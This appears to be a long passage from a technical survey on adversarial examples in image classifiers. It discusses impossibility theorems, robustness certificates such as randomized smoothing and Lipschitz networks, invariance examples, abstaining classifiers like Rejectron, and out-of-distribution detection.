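More recent work moves the randomness from the data to the network. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) fixes a single input and chooses the network's weights at random. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, and every rotation of those weights is equally likely. For activation functions with σ(−t) = −σ(t), at least half of the rotated inputs get an output of 0 or more, and at least half get 0 or less. By concentration of measure on the set of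 rotations, almost every rotated input is then close to a point where the output changes sign.

The theorem covers only untrained networks. For a fully connected one with 3,072 inputs, the probability is at least 97% that some change of at most 22% of the input's norm changes the answer, unless the output at that input is exactly 0. This result requires neither labels nor a data distribution, so it applies to a grey frame as much as to a photograph. For a mid-grey CIFAR frame, however, 22% of the norm is about 6, several times the usual 2-norm distance of 1.74.

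### Do photographs meet the premise?

At the usual CIFAR budget of 1.74 in the 2-norm, Shafahi and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing once U, the limit on a class's density, exceeds about 146,000. A class that is uniform on the cube after leaving out just 1/256 of the range of each of the 3,072 values already has a density of about 167,000. Such a class would hardly be safer than a uniform one, since one could apply the theorem to the slightly smaller cube instead. But photographs are confined much more tightly, and to a region that isn't a cube, so the same argument doesn't cover them.

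If photographs lie on a manifold with no volume, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little uniform noise to every pixel, which gives the manifold volume and makes the density finite. With noise of up to 8 grey levels either way, however, the density around a single CIFAR image is still about 10³⁶⁹⁴, and the bound guarantees nothing for budgets below about 52, almost the length of the cube's longest diagonal, 55. A class that spreads over some 20 dimensions would have a lower density, but unless it is heavily folded, the exponent would fall by only a few dozen.

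Shafahi and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data distribution rather than its dimension. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of copies, which multiplies all 2-norm distances between images by b. They prove that the best achievable robustness grows by the same factor, so the enlarged digits are no harder to defend. Standard networks were still much more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, so the training must be at fault. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than networks trained on digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although both have just over 3,000 coordinates per image.

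Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by shrinking the same high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes. As resolution increased, the volume that each class occupied shrank exponentially, contrary to what most of the theorems assume. Attacks still became easier, both on standard networks and on networks designed to be robust. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class needed only slightly larger perturbations than untargeted attacks, and this difference also shrank as resolution increased. The trend matches the theorems' prediction, although the data do not satisfy their conditions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data's geometry or the networks' architecture causes it.

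*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, reaches a similar verdict on the sphere theorem, calling it "a warning about geometry". The book's answer to whether the theorem explains adversarial examples in practice is "likely not by itself". Other current theory still needs the premise. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that results on the number of parameters a robust network needs rely on isoperimetry because this assumption limits how well a slowly changing function can fit random labels.

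### Data that occupy very little volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask which distributions allow a robust classifier. They call a class "concentrated" if nearly all of its probability lies in a set of exponentially small volume. The term is confusing because concentration of measure is almost the opposite property. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized", which is clearer.

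Pal and colleagues first prove that localization is necessary. If the inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 and a classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of at most δ at a 2-norm budget of r, then at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most Ce⁻ⁿʳ, where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class. This is because an input is safe only if it lies inside the region for its class and at least r from the boundary, and almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its boundary. Shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its volume.

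Pal and colleagues infer that photographs are probably localized, since people classify them robustly. The strength of this conclusion depends on C. If 95% of the data are dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is robust and has a risk of 5%, so the theorem implies little about how the dogs are distributed.

Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that contains all but δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability may lie within 2r of the other classes' sets. A classifier that outputs k within r of Sₖ, with the overlaps between these regions removed, then has a risk of at most δ + γ at budget r. The proof relies on separation, much as Yang and colleagues' theorem does, but it allows some exceptions.

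Their example uses a sphere, with distance measured as the angle between two points. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, with a density chosen so that all distances from P up to 0.1 are equally likely. Class 2 is uniform on the rest of the sphere, and the two classes have equal probability. The classifier answers 1 within 0.1 of P and 2 elsewhere. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker can push a tenth of class 1 across the boundary. In high dimensions, almost none of class 2 is close enough to cross, so the risk is about 5%. The density of class 1 is unbounded near P, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing here.

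Pal and colleagues' positive result does not contradict the impossibility theorems, which assume that the data are more spread out, and it does not provide a way to find a robust classifier. It also relies on the class of x, so the classifier they construct is right about x′ only if the perturbation has not changed the correct class. The result therefore depends on truth proximity as much as Shafahi and colleagues' negative one does.

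### Do attacks leave the data manifold?

Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary infinity-norm attacks usually leave the data manifold, so theorems about errors in the support don't describe those attacks, and the labels of points off the manifold matter. For their synthetic letters, they knew the manifold exactly and could search for the point on it nearest to each attacked image. That point was almost always the original image, which means the attacks had left the manifold almost at right angles. They found similar results on handwritten letters and digits, using a flat approximation of the manifold through each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

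This is good evidence that the attacked images are off-support, but weaker evidence that attackers prefer directions off the manifold. The search kept the letter and typeface fixed and varied only shift, shear, scale and rotation, so the points it could reach form a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the 784-pixel image space. A random perturbation would also be nearly perpendicular to such a manifold, as with Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles.

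Stutz and colleagues also found on-manifold adversarial examples, though these were harder to find. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, this means that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of attack on real images in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. A pixel attack changes the image directly, while a latent attack changes the code from which a generative model produces the image, keeping the class fixed. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack.

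| Images | Training | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | On pixel attacks | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST | On latent attacks | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | On pixel attacks | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | On latent attacks | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | On pixel attacks | 38.9% | 7.2% |
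| ImageNet | On latent attacks | 0.0% | 27.5% |

Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. On MNIST, a network trained on both kinds kept about 96% accuracy under each. Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often, but for networks with standard training that is true only on CIFAR-10. The attack budgets are also not comparable. A pixel attack on CIFAR-10 could change each value by 8 grey levels, while a latent attack could change the code by 0.1, which may move the image much farther.

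The generative model only approximates the manifold, as in Stutz and colleagues' experiments, and an image it generates for the class "cat" may not look like a cat. So a successful latent attack is not necessarily an error on the support.

Xiao and colleagues therefore tried another approximation that keeps the perturbation small in pixels. They restricted a 2-norm attack on CIFAR-10 to the 500 directions in which images of the class vary most, and then to the 500 in which they vary least. A standard network's accuracy fell to 12% under the first attack and 22% under the second, compared with about 5% under an unrestricted attack. Directions in which photographs vary are somewhat more useful to the attacker. But a flat 500-dimensional space is far larger than the manifold of natural images, whose dimension was estimated earlier at about 20, so many of these supposedly on-manifold images are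 probably off-support as well.

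## Robustness certificates when labels change or are missing

The impossibility theorems limit every classifier, while a robustness certificate concerns one trained classifier f and one input x. The certificate consists of a radius R and a proof that f gives the same answer to every input within R of x. This rules out every attack within that radius, whereas the failure of one attack doesn't rule out a better one.

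Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a robustness certificate proves that a prediction is "stable", not that it is "correct". If the classifier f is confidently wrong about x, it stays wrong throughout the certified ball around x. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true class while the classifier is in use, and they write that "no current paradigm comes close".

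A stable answer is correct throughout the ball only if it is the correct class for x and for every other input in the ball. Researchers check the answer at x against a test label but assume truth proximity for the rest of the ball. In the interval example with the true boundary at 0.8, a classifier that switches at 0 can have a valid certificate of radius 0.5 at every data point, although its error-region risk is 0.15.

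### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often to these noisy copies. If f gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g returns the same class everywhere within a 2-norm distance of

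R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function. Take σ = 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, and R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

A typical noise vector on a CIFAR image is much longer, about 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 28. But the noise spreads this length over 3,072 directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 in any one, while an attacker can put the whole perturbation into a single direction.

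With two classes, the proof bounds how far class A's share of the noisy copies can fall when the attacker moves x by δ, which shifts every copy by δ as well. Among base classifiers that give class A to 99% of the copies around x, the share falls most for one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the shift, that classifier gives class A to a share Φ(2.33 − ‖δ‖/σ) of the copies. With σ = 0.5, this share is 91% for a perturbation of length 0.5 and 50% for one of length 1.16. Beyond that length, class A can lose its majority, so these probabilities alone cannot prove a larger radius.

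Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies were classified the same way, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 would be only about 1.9.

None of these steps uses a correct class for the noisy copies, and the theorem assumes nothing about f. Labels matter only in training. Almost all noisy images are off-support, so a network trained on ordinary photographs may classify them badly. Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy photographs, giving each the label of its original. The noisy photograph is at a distance of about 28 from the original, far beyond any usual adversarial budget. If the noise hides the object, the copied label is wrong and may make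 the base classifier less accurate, but the certificates remain valid.

### A certificate for a blank frame

One can run the same procedure on a mid-grey frame, whose noisy copies are just static. If f classifies 99% of them as frogs, g returns "frog" with a certified radius of 1.16. The certificate is valid because g returns "frog" for every image within that distance, but it does not establish whether "frog" is correct.

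If the frame and everything else in the ball belong to the nonrelevant class, the certificate proves that g is wrong throughout the ball. But the ball may contain an image that does have a class. For example, a frame with four pixels 85 grey levels lighter than the rest might look like a distant airplane, and it is about 1.15 away from the blank frame. The certificate would then guarantee that g classifies the airplane as a frog.

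Lipschitz networks, the main alternative to smoothing, have the same limitation. Their design guarantees that moving the input by a distance r changes the vector of class scores by at most Lr, for a known constant L. In the 2-norm, the certified radius is the top score's lead over the runner-up, divided by L√2. Computing it takes one run of the network and no random sampling. Since the formula doesn't use the correct label, a blank frame gets a certificate whenever its top two scores differ.

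The constant L is essential because a large lead for the top class does not by itself guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues show this with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network's top class leads by 10.2 at that image but loses its lead within a distance of 0.07, while a Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image.

A certificate can also be false because of a programming error. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than they could have if the certificates were correct. Better code can prevent such failures, but it doesn't help when the correct class changes inside the ball.

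### Invariance examples

A network's output can stay the same when an input changes in ways that matter to people. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. In a follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), they looked for such changes inside the norm balls used to measure robustness.

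The follow-up defines two kinds of adversarial example using an oracle O that assigns every input one of C classes. In the familiar kind, the classifier's output changes from x to x′ even though O(x′) = O(x). In an invariance example, the output stays the same even though O(x′) ≠ O(x).

This oracle is total, so it must assign a digit even to an image from which an attacker has erased the digit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues let the oracle return ⊥, a "garbage class" for images that people cannot label. For an x that f classifies correctly, x′ is then an invariance example within budget r if

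- f(x′) = f(x);
- O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥;
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Erasing a 3 no longer produces an invariance example, but turning it into a 5 does if the classifier still labels it a 3. The garbage class plays the same role here as Petersen and Zech's nonrelevant class.

Jacobsen and colleagues use the two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, to show that one flaw can cause both kinds of error. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, so it can only underestimate that distance. It still gets nearly every random test point right. An attacker can change the classifier's answer without changing the class by moving a point around the outer sphere so that more of its length lies in the ignored coordinates. The attacker can also start on the inner sphere and lengthen the ignored part by about 0.7, which moves the point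 to the outer sphere and changes its class but leaves the classifier's answer the same. Error-region risk counts both kinds of error, but prediction-change risk misses the second kind, the invariance examples.

### The trade-off argument

Tramèr and colleagues' argument applies to any distance that is misaligned with the oracle's labels. A distance is misaligned if, for some input x, an input of the same class is at least as far from x as an input of another class. Pixel norms are clearly misaligned for photographs.

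Let r*(x) be the smallest change that gives x a different real class, and let x₂ be an input at that distance with a different class. If the distance is misaligned at x, some other input x₁ has the same class as x but is at least as far away as x₂. What happens next depends on the radius within which the classifier is robust:

- If the radius is smaller than r*(x), x₁ lies outside the ball, so the classifier may get it wrong.
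- If the radius is at least r*(x), x₂ lies inside the ball. The classifier must give x₂ the class of x, which is wrong.

For example, replacing a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changed the image by 19 in the 2-norm. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that is robust at a radius of 19 must therefore label the pineapple a goldfinch, but robustness only at a smaller radius does not rule out errors caused by this noise.

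The argument establishes that robustness in a norm ball, whatever the radius, cannot by itself guarantee correct answers on every input that has a class. This is less than the title "Fundamental Tradeoffs" suggests. Robustness over too large a radius forces an error, while too small a radius only allows one, and a classifier that agrees with the oracle on every input that has a class makes neither error.

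### Digits that change class within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits and asked 40 people to label them, to measure how often classes change within common budgets. An automated method altered 100 randomly chosen test digits to resemble digits of other classes, and one of the researchers edited 50 more by hand. Each participant labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. A digit's class counted as changed if at least 70% of participants gave it the same new label.

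| Alteration | Share of digits that changed class |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| About 26 pixels changed, automated | 55% |
| Each pixel changed by at most 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Each pixel changed by at most 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Each pixel changed by at most 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Each pixel changed by at most 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At a budget of 0.3, balls around MNIST training digits of different classes never overlap, so the copied labels are consistent with one another, but the experiment shows that many of them are wrong.

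The researchers then tested networks on the digits that had changed class. Robust accuracy in the table is again measured against the original labels. Binary-ABS is a defence that rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying the image.

| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
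| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The agreement figures come from only a few dozen images. They are also less surprising than they look, because a network that is robust around a digit must keep its old answer when the digit changes class within the budget. A more informative result is that training also affects how networks respond to changes larger than the training budget. A network trained at 0.3 has little robustness at 0.4, but even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

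A certificate does not prevent a network from keeping the original label when a digit's class has changed. One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The class had changed for 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the hand-edited ones, so a network that always returned the original label would be expected to agree with people equally often.

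The certificates are mathematically correct, but they make the error-region risk very high. If 88% of digits can change class within the budget and the network is certified on 87%, at least 75% of digits must fall into both groups. The network is wrong about a perturbed version of every one of them. (The 88% comes from only 50 digits, so the true figure could be somewhat different.)

### Why ordinary accuracy does not reveal the problem

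A network can be too robust and still do well on test data. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, and this feature survives perturbations of 0.4. It would probably be far less useful on digits that nobody had centred and cleaned up.

Tramèr and colleagues give a simple model of this effect. Each input has a feature x₁, which is 1/2 or −1/2, and a feature x₂, which is 1 or −1. The oracle depends only on the sign of x₁, but in the collected data x₂ almost always has the same sign as x₁. They attribute this match to people removing unusual inputs when they clean datasets.

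A classifier that returns the sign of x₂ keeps its high accuracy under any infinity-norm perturbation of up to 0.99. But an attacker can move x₁ by slightly more than 1/2 and change the correct class of any input without changing the classifier's answer. As with the two dictators, the two features are hard to tell apart from the data, but an attacker can easily change one without changing the other.

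If researchers know which features should not matter, they can vary those features during training. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted training digits before attacking them, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often on digits altered to change their class. Networks trained this way with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Smaller radii

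The simplest remedy is to choose a radius so small that the class almost never changes within it. This assumes that the oracle gives every input in the ball a class and that the class is the same throughout, but it requires no labels outside the ball.

For CIFAR-10, researchers often use a 2-norm radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The assumption is plausible at that distance. The attacks that made people see a road in a picture of a house could move an image about 12 times as far.

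However, such a certificate covers very little. Brightening a CIFAR image by one grey level moves it by 0.22, which is outside the ball. Adaptive radii could certify more around inputs that are far from other classes, but setting them requires someone to decide where those classes begin.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends small norm balls as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses. It argues that nobody can fully formalise which images mean the same thing, so researchers should at least secure the small changes they can define. This is a good reason to use small balls, as long as the class stays the same within them. For many MNIST digits, the class changes within a ball of radius 0.3, so a model should not be required to be robust throughout that ball.

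### Distances closer to perception

Another remedy is to change the shape of the ball. Wang and colleagues would measure distance in the oracle's own features, but nobody has access to those for human vision. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) instead uses LPIPS, the learned measure of visual similarity that also appears in oracle-aligned training. LPIPS compares the activations two images produce in a fixed neural network, using weights fitted to people's judgments of similarity.

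Their classifier stores learned examples of each class, called prototypes, and gives an input the class of the nearest one. If the nearest prototype of the predicted class is at distance 0.5 and the nearest of any other class is at 0.9, the certified radius is (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2. Moving the input by 0.2 can raise the smaller distance to at most 0.7 and lower the larger one to no less than 0.7. The proof works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including LPIPS. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy an earlier network, trained against LPIPS perturbations, achieved under attack.

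Voráček and Hein acknowledge that judging whether two images have the same content would require a human oracle. Their method instead uses LPIPS, a distance computed with a network, and assumes that people give the same class to images that LPIPS places close together. The 2018 results on hidden activations are a reason for caution, because images that look different to people can produce almost the same activations in a network. LPIPS combines several layers, which may make such failures rarer. LPIPS doesn't help with meaningless inputs, since a blank frame also has a nearest prototype.

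### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best certified results in the 2-norm, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled Lipschitz networks up to two billion parameters and reported these results:

| Dataset | 2-norm radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
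|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Cohen and colleagues had already reached 37% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 in 2019, using smoothing. Their certificates took 110 seconds per image and had a small chance of being wrong, whereas a Lipschitz network needs one pass and no sampling. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the usual method does not apply.

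Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and has a certificate for at the chosen radius. One minus certified accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the corrupted-instance risk. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table, that risk is at most 18.3% on the test images at a radius of 0.14.

The measure uses the label of the original photograph and includes no check that perturbed images keep their class. Nobody could inspect every image in a ball, but researchers could repeat the MNIST experiment at the radii in the table by asking people to label images that someone had perturbed to try to change their class. At 0.14 they would probably find few changes of class. The check matters more at larger radii, especially for photographs of small objects, which even a small 2-norm perturbation can hide, as Tramèr and colleagues note. At a radius of 1, an attacker can change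 100 values by 25 grey levels each.

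## Classifiers that may refuse to answer

When a smoothed classifier labels a blank frame "frog", every other class on its list would be just as wrong. Abstention lets the classifier return "no class", written ⊥, instead. Researchers then need a new scoring rule, because a classifier that always refuses never names a wrong class.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, adapts corrupted-instance risk. For an input x with label y, the classifier h fails if either

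- h(x) ≠ y, so that refusing the unaltered input is an error; or
- some x′ in Bᵣ(x) gets a class other than y.

The classifier must therefore answer correctly on ordinary inputs but may refuse altered ones. In the interval example, suppose it answers 0 on [−2, −1], 1 on [1, 2] and ⊥ everywhere else. An attacker must move an input into the other interval to cause an error, so the risk is 0 at every budget below 2. Without refusals, a risk of 0 is possible only up to a budget of 1, where balls from different classes begin to overlap.

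Under this rule, every input in the ball still has the label y. If an attacker turns a 3 into a 5 within the budget, the answer "5" counts as an error but a refusal does not. By refusing, a classifier can avoid the wrong answer "3", which ordinary robustness would require. The rule is also lenient, because a classifier is not penalised for refusing to classify the panda image with faint noise, even though anyone can still recognise the panda.

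### Building in a refusal

In the simplest design, the classifier refuses if its largest softmax probability is below a threshold, say 0.9. Standard networks would often still label noise, because their confidence on it is often above the threshold. The same threshold would make robust networks refuse most photographs, because their confidence is usually lower even when they are right.

One can instead add a "none of these" class and train on examples of it. But networks tend to learn what those examples have in common rather than that they show none of the other classes, as Nguyen and colleagues found with fooling images and Ahmed and colleagues found with blank ones.

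A network can also be trained for low confidence on similar examples, without an extra class. It learns to give all classes nearly equal probabilities on unfamiliar images, and refuses to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. Hein and colleagues' network, trained this way on noise, remained much more confident about adversarially perturbed photographs than about adversarially perturbed noise.

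Other methods provably keep confidence low on unfamiliar inputs. In 2019, Meinke and Hein combined a network with two density models, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar ones. The final probabilities are a weighted average of the network's probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes, with weights that depend on the two densities. With ten classes, if the equal probabilities get nine times as much weight as the network's at some input, the confidence there is at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, whatever the network computes.

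In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues computed an upper bound on a network's confidence throughout an infinity-norm ball around an unfamiliar image, and trained the network to keep that bound low. They used interval arithmetic, for which Petersen and Zech give a general algorithm. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The neuron's value is 0.7 before the attack and can range from 0.4 to 1.0 during it. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for each class score that contains every value the score can take, though it may be wider than necessary. If no class score can exceed another by more than 0.5 anywhere in the ball, a ten-class network's confidence stays below 16% there.

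Such a certificate only requires someone to judge that a confident answer would be wrong for the image at the centre, which need not have a correct class.

### Learning when test inputs can be anything

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop the perturbation budget altogether. Training examples come from a distribution P, but test inputs may come from any distribution Q, or an adversary may choose them one by one. The learner returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. With f as the labelling function, two quantities must be small:

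- errors on answered inputs: Pr over Q[ x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x) ];
- refusals on ordinary inputs: Pr over P[ x is not in S ].

The guarantees do not directly limit how often the classifier refuses inputs from the test distribution Q, since refusing all of them may be right if they are all unfamiliar. However, its refusal rate on Q is at most its refusal rate on the training distribution P plus the total variation distance between P and Q.

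The learner also needs to see the test inputs, without their labels, before it chooses S. Otherwise an adversary could find one input that h gets wrong and submit it repeatedly. In a batch, those copies stand out as a suspicious cluster.

The Rejectron algorithm takes n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs. It assumes that f belongs to a known class of functions C with finite VC dimension d.

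1. Choose a function h in C that classifies every training example correctly.
2. Find a function c in C that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the still-answered test inputs as possible.
3. If c disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, refuse every input where c and h differ, and return to step 2.

Ordinary training can carry out step 2 on a dataset with n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled by h, and one copy of each still-answered test input, labelled with the opposite of h's answer. The function in C with the fewest errors on this dataset is the c that step 2 needs. This approach assumes a training method that always finds the best function, which nobody has for neural networks.

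In a simple example, C is the set of threshold functions on the line, and h is the classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at 0.8. An adversary places 300 of 1,000 test inputs at 0.5, where h answers 0. A function that switches at 0.4 also fits all the training data but answers 1 at 0.5. With ε = 0.1, a disagreement of 30% is too large, so Rejectron refuses to answer on all inputs from 0.4 up to 0.8. If the other 700 test inputs are ordinary, Rejectron then finds almost no further disagreement and stops.

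The bound on errors follows because f is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong about more than a share ε of the test inputs it still answered, Rejectron could have chosen c = f and would not have stopped. Rejectron also refuses more than a share ε of the test inputs in each round, so it runs for fewer than 1/ε rounds. It never refuses a training example, and a rule that accepts every training example and is built from so few functions will probably accept most new inputs from P.

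Goldwasser and colleagues set

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron then refuses at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs and misclassifies at most a fraction 2ε of inputs from Q. For threshold functions, which have VC dimension d = 1, these limits are 3.2% and 6.3% when n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05. But with 50,000 training images, ε exceeds 1 once d passes about 540, and modern networks have VC dimensions in the millions.

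Some errors or refusals are unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can bring errors plus refusals below a constant times √(d/n), so halving this bound takes four times as much data. If the best function in C is itself wrong 2% of the time, no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals will both be below √(0.02/8), or 5%.

They tested a simplified version on eight handwritten lower-case letters. In one test set, half the images were ordinary, and the other half consisted of a few misclassified letters, each repeated 3,000 times with one pixel slightly changed. A model trained to tell training images from test images could refuse most of the repeats while refusing few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain but doesn't look at the test batch, had a reported error rate of 77%. (That figure probably covers only the repeated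 letters, since half the test set was ordinary and SelectiveNet made almost no mistakes on ordinary letters.)

In another test set, half the images were upper-case letters, and nearly all the images that SelectiveNet refused were among these. An upper-case A has an obvious class, and the experiment gave it the same label as a lower-case one. SelectiveNet was therefore refusing images that were unfamiliar but had a correct class.

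Later papers study how much computation this kind of learning requires. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) gives evidence that it is computationally harder than ordinary learning with perfect labels but easier than learning with arbitrary label noise. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms that remain efficient in high dimensions, for basic types of classifier such as those with a single flat boundary.

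In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extend Rejectron to sequences of actions. Their learner copies an expert but stops when another policy that is equally consistent with the expert's demonstrations would act differently. For example, a car trained on dry roads could pull over in a blizzard. For deterministic policies, they prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the length of the journey only through the total cost a journey can incur and the size of the policy class.

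### Does Rejectron need a total labelling function?

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that every input has a correct class. Their function f assigns 0 or 1 to each input, even static, and stays the same between training and testing.

However, Rejectron uses f only on the training examples, so its bound on errors in the test batch holds for every function in C that fits the training labels. In the interval example, the bound holds at once for true boundaries of −0.8, 0 and 0.79. Nobody has to decide which boundary is right, or whether inputs in the gap have a class at all, as long as some function in C agrees with all the labels that exist.

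The assumption matters more for inputs on which all the candidates agree. Rejectron refuses inputs on which the candidates in C disagree, and these need not be the inputs that lack a correct label. For example, every threshold function that fits the interval data outputs 1 at the input 50, so Rejectron also outputs 1 there, even if every test input is 50. If 50 is a meaningless input, the classifier should have refused it, but outputting 1 is not an error under the theorem.

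### Birds and bicycles

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that needs labels only for images people agree about. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers have the model's code and weights and may submit any image, not only slightly altered test images (Google Research, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*). They win if every human judge says the image unambiguously shows one of the two objects and the model confidently names the other.

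Models may abstain on anything an attacker submits, but they must correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images. Half of the prize money was to go to the first defence that survived for 90 days.

Static and blank frames need no label under these rules, because an image can break a defence only if the judges unanimously call it a bird or a bicycle. The unanimity requirement still creates a boundary between images that count and images that don't, and this boundary depends on the number of judges. If each judge independently has a 95% chance of calling an image a bicycle, three judges agree on "bicycle" 86% of the time and ten judges 60% of the time. A model could also win by refusing every image slightly unlike the clean ones, including altered birds that anyone would recognise. A win would therefore show that a model avoids confident mistakes, but not that it recognises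 altered images.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that change pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. The contest would begin once defences had conclusively beaten them. The project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists a Google Brain baseline from 1 October 2018. With 20% of the images left unanswered, its accuracy was 98.8% on the easiest of five tests and 2.5% on the hardest. The page still describes the warm-up as under way, so the contest apparently never began.

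### Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs

In Brown and colleagues' contest, people check whether each image an attacker submits has a class. A detector in use has to do this without human help, usually after training only on inputs that have a class. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies when a classifier can learn to detect inputs that come from outside its training distribution. The learner trains on examples of K classes. At test time, a share α of the inputs comes from a second, unknown distribution. The only correct answer for these inputs is an extra class, K + 1, so the classifier must refuse to assign them to any of the K classes. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm approaches the lowest possible error as training data accumulate, for every pair of distributions under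 consideration.

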